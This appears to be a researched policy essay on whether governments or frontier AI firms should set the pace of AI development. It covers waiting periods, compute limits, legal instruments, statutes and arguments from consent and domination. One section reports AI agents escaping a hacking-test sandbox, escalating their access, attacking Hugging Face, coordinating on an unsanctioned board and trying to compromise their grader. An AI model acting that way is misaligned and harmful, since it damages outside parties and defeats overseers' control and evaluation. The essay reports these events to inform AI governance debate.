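# Should governments or AI companies set the pace of frontier AI development?

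## Who sets the pace of frontier AI development now

Frontier AI development is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies, called *frontier developers*, do most of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In September 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that their own work should slow down, a rare consensus described in the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The gravest fear is of an *extinction-level risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally irreversible loss of human control over AI.

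For now, each developer sets its own pace, influenced by rivals, investors and the supply of chips and electricity. The main AI statutes cover disclosure, testing and incident reports rather than speed, and developers have published no agreement among themselves about how fast to go. Congress is considering bills and drafts but, as of early December 2026, has no consensus on any of them.

### What pace means, and what changes it

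Pace here means the rate at which the best models become more capable, not the rate at which companies release products. A developer can keep a model from the public and still use it internally to write code, run experiments and help design the next model.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes three measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November. The company stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. This mostly affects customers, but the other two measures directly affect the pace of development. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. And for 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research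 on future models.

One way to control the pace is to limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. More compute has generally meant more capable models, so a cap on the size of a training run, or a shortage of chips or power, slows development. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Los Angeles Times that governments could limit the electricity and water that data centres receive. In November, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It is unclear whether such measures slow training, since a company can often build elsewhere.

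The US government already uses the law to influence the pace of AI development by limiting foreign developers' access to computing power, but it does not impose these limits on American developers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), its export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule targeting a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The department has not applied the controls strictly. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

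A newer way to control the pace is to restrict the use of AI in AI research. *Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, in its full form without human involvement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that started the September debate, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. A rule could require human approval at certain steps of that process, or impose a *waiting period*, such as Anthropic's 14 days, during which a new model may not be used to build the next one.

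How much a waiting period slows development depends on how long each generation of models takes. Suppose a developer needs six months to get from one model to the next and can't begin work on the successor until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the cycle by about 8 percent, and a 90-day wait by about half. If automated research cut the cycle to one month, the 14-day wait would lengthen it by almost half, and the 90-day wait would quadruple it. A fixed wait therefore has the most effect when the feedback loop is fastest, which is when its advocates most want it. The real delay is shorter than these figures suggest, because the developer's staff and older models can continue research during the wait.

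The last lever is a safety test that a developer must pass before it trains a model further or releases it. Such a test may delay a project by a week or stop it altogether, depending on who writes the test and what counts as a pass. It also requires a way to measure the danger. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that regulation will carry less weight until "scientifically valid" ways of testing models exist.

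### Four ways to make a pace rule

A *pace rule* is any rule that limits how fast AI capabilities advance. The same rule can take four legal forms, which differ in who decides and who can respond to a breach.

| Instrument | Who decides | Whom the rule binds | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitment | One developer | That developer | Mainly its own staff, investors and customers |
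| Private agreement | Competing developers | The developers that join | The other members, by retaliating or walking out |
| Supervised agreement | Developers, with a government's authorisation | The developers that join | The supervising government, as far as its authorisation reaches |
| Public law | A legislature, or an agency under its authority | Every developer the law covers | A regulator or prosecutor, with review in court |

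Anthropic's 14-day wait is a unilateral commitment. Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer, but Anthropic could also shorten or drop it.

If OpenAI and Google promised Anthropic that they would observe the same 14-day wait for as long as Anthropic did, the three firms would have a private agreement. The wait would still be 14 days, but each firm would slow down because the others did. Each would lose less ground to the others by waiting, but the agreement would be subject to *antitrust law*, which forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade. A *holdout*, a developer that stays outside the agreement and keeps its own pace, would have no obligation under it.

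Under a supervised agreement, the three firms would negotiate the 14-day wait and submit it to the government for authorisation, and an agency would check their training records to make sure nobody started early. Under public law, a statute or regulation would impose the wait on the holdouts too, and a developer that thought it unlawful could go to court. Amodei's proposal to Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days, reported in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), is an example of this version. Of the four versions, only Anthropic's promise to itself exists.

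### From the Hugging Face incident to the September essay

The events that put the pace of AI development on the agenda began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but they got out. According to OpenAI's account, as retold in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, raised their own access rights until they reached a machine with an internet connection, and concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, might hold the solutions to the test.

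About 1,200 agents took part in the escape, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Roughly 95 percent of them ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra. A developer can therefore slow its own work sharply when it chooses to, though OpenAI did so after the harm had occurred.

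Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small, as Amodei concedes. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast may be wrong, but a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered most of these agents, because they ran a model that OpenAI had not released.

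The same month, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The statement said that the companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

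Even the signatories of that modest request disagreed considerably in their comments in The Decoder. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but not that they support any particular mechanism.

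In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and asked for an actual slowdown. He defined pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. He said explicitly that this does not mean halting training. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, he argued, and an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

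His plan had three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each developer admits outside assessors with access close to that of an employee, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
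3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes it possible to verify pacing but does not slow development. The second and third steps contain the limits, which no single company can put in place alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that, in the second step, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed down more than that, projects under the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

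### What the executives endorsed

Berkowitz logged the replies, which came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, quoted the essay after an hour and wrote "Dario is right." He had conspicuously stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but he promised nothing. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote in the evening that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through, which endorsed the aim without committing Google to anything.

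Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the most definite answer. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators with employee-like access at OpenAI too. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but, the Los Angeles Times reports, said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. Judging by these posts, two of the four men committed their companies to Amodei's first step, and none committed to a particular speed.

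David Sacks, a former Trump official, wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic were serious about slowing down, they could do so without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, they were seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees.

President Trump refused. He said "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reproduces a post from that month in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. China's state-run *Global Times* also criticized the essay, treating it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

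The White House had privately considered a public-private regulator and even drafted an executive order, until Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia objected in public, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn based on a report by The Information. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the government to help, but the White House then told them to reach a consensus within the industry first.

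### Whether the firms have an agreement

No published document binds two or more frontier developers to a pace rule. Four subscribers to AI services allege in a class action that the exchange of 12 September was itself an unlawful agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But in October AI companies were still asking Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could pursue a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The companies therefore probably did not believe they had already agreed to one, though public sources cannot rule out a secret understanding.

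The closest thing to a joint institution is a planned standards body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the American organisation that oversees brokers. It would have no government oversight, and its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 lists its tasks as supporting outside testing before deployment, setting rules for reporting incidents, giving guidance on how developers should keep their earlier promises, and accrediting auditors. The list does not include limiting the speed of development. Meta would probably stay outside the first round of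 assessments.

Developers have signed two wider agreements. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document on internal controls and outside audits. It does not change who sets the pace, because it makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. In November, ten companies and six governments backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that Google, Meta, the United States and China have not signed, and that nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced.

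Developers also do not seem to have kept a common pace since September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched or announced products on 7 and 8 October, which International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* took as a sign that nobody had paused. Launches are weak evidence, because releasing a product is not the same as developing a more capable model. Better evidence came at the end of November, when, as Constantin notes, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its newest Gemini model one day before Anthropic announced its delay. Both companies had shared the September mood, but Anthropic was holding back on automated research while Google DeepMind was advertising the results of its own.

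### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois also has a statute on frontier developers, SB 315. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

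The Californian, New York and European laws contain no waiting period and no ceiling on compute. Their compute thresholds, 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the EU, only determine which models the rules cover. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but this power does not extend to training in California.

SB 53 does let California hold a developer to a pace the developer has set for itself, because a developer that fails to comply with its own published framework can face a civil penalty. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, the state could penalise a breach. But Anthropic could also rewrite the framework, provided it published the change and its reasons.

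Australia announced on 10 November that it will legislate mandatory security controls, independent evaluation and incident reporting for frontier companies, under a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published draft legislation or a start date.

In September, Senate negotiators worked on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. Representative Lori Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement,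 according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would let officials see how fast AI is improving itself but would not give them a limit to enforce. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities. Their ban would limit how capable AI can become, but not how quickly companies approach that limit.

The president could veto any of these bills and, according to the Associated Press, has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

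## The case for public law

No statute limits how fast AI capabilities may advance. The case for passing one doesn't depend on the companies being reckless. It would stand even if every chief executive were careful and sincere, because its complaint is about who gets to decide. It runs in four steps:

1. Frontier development imposes an extinction-level risk on people who have not consented to it and cannot leave.
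2. Whoever imposes such a risk may not be the judge of how much of it is acceptable.
3. Only a public authority can give the people at risk a say, publish its reasons, hear objections and bind every developer.
4. The pace of frontier development therefore belongs to public law.

If AI might kill everyone, somebody should slow down, but that alone doesn't show that government must be involved, because companies can slow down on their own. OpenAI's leaders accept the danger without concluding that government should act. On 30 November, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that they gave government no role and described no enforcement.

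A LessWrong post, *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, bases the right amount of constraint on the size of the risk and the cost and feasibility of the measure. By those criteria, even an enormous risk could be left to the companies if they would handle it better than officials. The case for government control also needs the claim that developers have no right to decide for everyone else, while a public authority can have that right.

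### A risk nobody agreed to

Anthropic told investors in its stock-market listing documents that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* gives the fuller wording, in which the danger depends on whether developers build and run advanced systems with enough safeguards and oversight. Companies list even remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filing is poor evidence of how large the risk is, though it does make it hard for Anthropic to call the risk imaginary.

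Investors who read the warning can decline to buy the shares, but people who own no shares and have never used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, face the same chance of dying and have no such choice. A family living beside a chemical plant can at least move, at some expense, but nobody can move away from human extinction. The probability of extinction matters a great deal in deciding how much delay is justified, but the argument about consent holds for any risk that is more than negligible.

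Consent can't be the whole test, though. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explained why in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He presumes that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others. Applied strictly, that right would forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Hansson therefore allows one person to expose another to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the other person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another about equally, and even people who don't drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

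Frontier AI might pass the advantage part of this test. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases, and a person with a fatal illness could reasonably want it sooner. It does much worse on fairness, because the risk isn't mutual. A farmer in Kenya doesn't endanger Anthropic's shareholders, and he has no stake in the company, which CBS News expects to be worth more than $1 trillion. Hansson's test therefore allows frontier development only on terms that are fair to the people in danger, and somebody has to judge whether the terms are good enough.

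One reason for a rule that covers all developers is that no single developer may be able to remove the risk. This is the case if every developer can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, because its rivals would build the same systems without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and argues that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He may be right about Anthropic, but Anthropic still couldn't remove the risk alone.

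### Judges in their own cause

Lawyers have long held that nobody should judge their own case, usually because they would be biased. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, applies this concern to developers, arguing that market incentives will probably push them to spend too little on safety because much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. The risk of extinction gives executives a weaker motive to prevent accidents than one might expect, even though they would die too.

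Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model a month earlier earns a company $5 billion and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80,000 lives. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is $10 million, or 1/500 of the gain. Each executive's added risk of dying is about the same as from a few skydives. A rational company that counted only its own losses would train the model early.

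Removing the bias would still leave a problem that the political philosopher Philip Pettit described in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit holds that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in her life at will, even if they never use it. He calls this condition domination. A slave with a kind master may go about his day undisturbed, but only because the master happens to be kind. The remedy is to give the person some control over that power, since even a kinder master could still interfere at will.

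Pettit had in mind power over people's choices, and his idea needs only a little extending to cover risk. An AI company doesn't tell the Kenyan farmer what to do, but a company that could end the farmer's life has power over every choice he has left. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Even if he means it, everyone else's protection then depends entirely on what Amodei comes to believe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong.

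Companies often restrain themselves without asking voters. Drug makers abandon trials, carmakers recall cars, and OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident. Nobody complained that OpenAI lacked a democratic mandate to pause. If a company needs no mandate to slow down, it may seem odd to say that it has no right to set its pace.

A company needs no permission to endanger people less, but when it decides how far to hold back, it also decides how much danger to leave in place. For example, Amodei admits, according to the Spanish-language site Diario TI, that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants Congress to impose. Anthropic was free to adopt the wait, but it was not entitled to decide for everyone at risk that 14 days is enough. The objection is therefore a good reason for public law to set a minimum level of caution, which any company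 may exceed. A decision by the whole industry to slow down would also affect outsiders, because it would delay cures for people who are ill now, so the companies shouldn't make that decision alone either.

### Why self-policing falls short

Amodei argues that one company's good conduct can lead others to improve, an effect he calls the Race to the Top. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting. The mechanism is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt and attract staff, such as publishing a risk report, but less plausible for delay, which would lose a company its lead.

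Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, attacked the idea of industry self-policing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), five days after Amodei's September essay. He grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial interests override sincerity, and observes that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

Karpf mainly objects to embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that their monitoring works because banks face the threat of enormous fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have no such legal requirement or threat of fines behind them. Karpf also sees a problem with pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, he expects them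 to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn the same, he expects the money to come from people invested in Anthropic's success. He likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

A statute would fix the first defect by making access compulsory and penalizing companies that refused. It wouldn't automatically fix the second, because governments also pay less than AI companies. Congress could have an agency collect a levy from developers and use it to pay the evaluators. That would remove the direct financial tie, but an evaluator might still hope to work for one of the developers later.

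Karpf also accused Amodei of wanting the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, but by the end of November that was no longer a fair description. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His reason is that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals behaved safely, one company that didn't could put the public at risk. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that he welcomed the voluntary White House Accord but made the same point about it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

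Amodei's objection to self-regulation is narrower than the argument from consent. He expects some company to break its commitments, so his objection would not apply if all of them reliably kept their promises. The argument from consent would still apply, because the companies would still be choosing the level of danger for everybody else.

Researchers doubted self-regulation well before the companies did. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), a paper by experts from universities, think tanks and industry, argued that frontier models are hard to govern because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm, and the abilities spread quickly to other people. It concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection. It suggested that voluntary certification might help, but that a government would probably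 have to empower a supervisor to find and punish violations, or require a licence to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one.

Some of them returned to the subject in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. They saw the episode as a sign of how weak self-regulation is. The board was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, but its most dramatic attempt to use its power failed when staff and investors objected. One boardroom fight proves little about companies in general, and critics of self-regulation still have to show that public regulators would do better. But it does show that a company's internal check can fail when the board tries to use it.

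### Why liability is not enough

A government can make companies careful without telling them how fast to go, by letting their victims sue. If a court can order a company to pay for injuries its product causes, the company has a reason to take care beforehand. This requires a surviving victim, a working court and a defendant with money. Extinction would leave none of them, and since companies know this in advance, the threat of damages doesn't deter them from causing it.

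The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability deters too little when the harm could exceed everything the defendant owns. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer pays nothing more if it is worse. Suppose an AI-designed disease killed ten million people. At $10 million a life, a conservative version of the figure American agencies use, the loss would be $100 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay only 1 percent of it.

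Insurance normally discourages carelessness, because insurers charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. But in a filing quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Irreversible harms pose a separate difficulty because a rule against them has to work before the first one occurs. Regulators learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. After an aircraft crash, for example, investigators find the cause and the rule changes. That method assumes there will be another chance, but some steps in AI can't be undone, even short of extinction. As an article in Just Security points out, once a company publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that encode what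 it has learned, nobody can withdraw the model.

The best proposal for fixing liability comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor who argued in 2024 that courts should penalize developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe leaves no one to compensate. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken. This depends on small accidents happening first, a victim suing, and a judge or jury putting a dollar value on the chance of human extinction. The proposal would be a useful addition to a pace rule, but it can't replace one, because the first serious accident might be the catastrophe itself.

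Courts can also act before any harm occurs, by ordering a company to stop. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court for such an order against OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX's AI division, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and argue that no other industry has the right to regulate itself when its products could kill everyone. Florida had already asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

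An order of this kind would be an exercise of public authority, so these lawsuits are consistent with the case for public law on who should decide. But a trial court is poorly suited to make the decision. The judge would have to invent a pace rule from a statute about business practices, with no staff to test models, and could apply it only to the companies in the case. OpenAI's reply to Florida, that policy should cover "the entire AI industry – not just one company", serves its own interests but is correct.

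TheZvi quotes Amodei as writing that regulation should add to existing liability rules, and that a company that complies with the regulation should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness.

### What a public authority adds

Even if companies should not set the pace alone, it doesn't follow that the state should set it. A panel of randomly chosen citizens might, or the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane offer a way to compare these options. They ask when an institution has the right to rule, so that people have reason to go along with its decisions even when they would have preferred others.

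They require an institution to respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and stick to its own declared purposes and procedures, but not to be perfectly just. It must also release enough information for outsiders to challenge what it does, and be willing to revise its terms in response. For international institutions, they also require the continued consent of democratic states.

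A well-run private body could satisfy much of this list. It could publish its reasons and hear complaints, but only for as long as its members wanted it to. Anthropic already gives access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Diario TI reports that METR found Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mainly because the company was using its own AI, but that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. That evidence bears directly on how fast AI is improving itself. A statute could require the company to show it to a regulator, and a court could require the regulator to explain how it responded.

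No private body can make a company follow its rules if the company refuses to join, and voters can't remove the body's leaders. These two points are the strongest support for the claim that "only" a public authority will do. The claim is weaker when it rests on the need to give reasons and hear objections, since a private body could at least imitate those practices.

The argument for public law also leaves open who drafts the rules. Another Lawfare article proposes that an industry body write binding rules and a government agency approve or change them, as American finance has done for nearly a century. That would satisfy the argument as long as the agency has final authority in practice. The same article reports that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. This suggests that a law setting the pace of AI development would have public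 support, though a poll can't authorise a rule.

Governments usually know less than the companies they regulate. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave this as his reason for having supported only disclosure laws in earlier years. He argued that detailed rules written before the dangers had taken shape would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real hazards. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough, chiefly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models threaten cybersecurity. He might be wrong, but governments' ignorance is mostly a reason to avoid detailed rules. A legislature can hire experts, and it can compel companies to hand over what they know, which no outsider can do at present.

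The strongest objection to the case for public law is that Congress represents only about 340 million of the world's eight billion people, or roughly 4 percent. If Anthropic may not decide for a Kenyan farmer because he never agreed to it, it is hard to see why Congress may, since he can't vote in its elections.

The answer given for companies partly applies here too. A law that slows American developers reduces the danger to the farmer, which doesn't require his permission, though it may also delay a medicine he needs. If Congress instead passed a law approving a fast pace, he would have as much reason to complain as before. A national law therefore has more authority over people abroad when it limits the risk to them than when it approves it.

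The rest of the answer has to come from other governments. Parekh reports that Amodei intends his principles for other countries' laws too. Ya Libnan reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Consent by democratic states, as in Buchanan and Keohane's standard, would give many people abroad an indirect voice, but it would do little for people whose governments aren't accountable to them.

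National laws also have limited reach. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that governments can regulate the use of AI at home fairly easily, but that the usual methods weaken at the global frontier, partly because compliance is so hard to verify (Koonin 2026). The United States could bind most of today's leading developers, since they are American, but not a Chinese one. Leaving aside how well real legislatures live up to the ideal, Congress would have a better claim to set the pace than the companies, but its claim would be incomplete until other governments joined.

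### What a pace law could contain

The most detailed outline of a pace law comes from the head of a company that it would bind. Amodei's essay of 30 November sets out five principles, which Stanton and Diario TI report as follows:

1. A developer assesses the risks every time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents. Sensitive details go to independent evaluators or regulators.
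2. Government agencies, or testers whom they license, examine frontier models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, for loss of control and for other threats to national security. The government can block a release, a training run or an internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can extend the wait, and safety research is exempt.
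5. An agency sets capability thresholds. If a model passes one without a matching improvement in safety and security, the agency can block its training or deployment.

In June Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of a dangerous model. By November he wanted it to be able to block training as well, which would cover models that a company never releases. Parekh explains that an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. He thinks the power to block, combined with the capability thresholds, comes close to a "license to train", because the government could stop a model even when no disaster was imminent.

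Such a large power could itself become arbitrary. If an official could halt a training run without giving reasons, Pettit's complaint about the kind master would apply to the official. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and in June he asked for protection against political favouritism. These safeguards are part of what would make the rule public law in the relevant sense.

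In September Amodei had also considered a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds, Parekh reports, because they reward a company for making its models safer instead of merely slowing it down. Thresholds require someone to measure capability and safety, which is much harder than counting chips. The essay proposes no values for them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* cites Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who think judging models one by one is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies would then carry on as before, with official approval.

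This criticism is a serious problem for the mandatory tests and the thresholds. It matters less for the waiting period, because an agency would only need to know that a model is much more capable than the last one. It also gives no reason to leave the decision with the companies, which can't measure the danger reliably either. If anything, it favours a blunter rule. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the proposed wait too short, and told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could address that concern, if it was willing to use the power.

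TheZvi suspects that a determined company could game any risk assessment, however it was specified, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping another of its own. Requiring companies to file these reports will achieve little unless someone has the power to reject bad ones.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, renewed his charge of regulatory capture. Ya Libnan quotes him as saying that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many companies that build small custom models cannot. Amodei's law would cover only frontier developers, so most of those companies would avoid the costs. But some safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards, and exempting small companies would not address that danger.

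Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. That power is much weaker than the one Amodei described a month later. Bullock wants someone else to write the strong version of the bill and Anthropic to then say publicly whether it supports it.

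## The case for coordination among the firms

The case for private coordination rests on the claims that companies can act sooner than legislatures and that they know more about their models than any official does. Even if Congress wanted a law setting the pace of development, it would need time to write one, while the leading developers could adopt a common waiting period next month if antitrust law let them. Supporters add that companies can drop a bad rule as soon as they recognize the problem, while a statute may stay in force for years. If an extinction-level risk could arrive within a year or two, a prompt rule from companies might save more lives than a late one from government, even if government is the right authority to set the pace.

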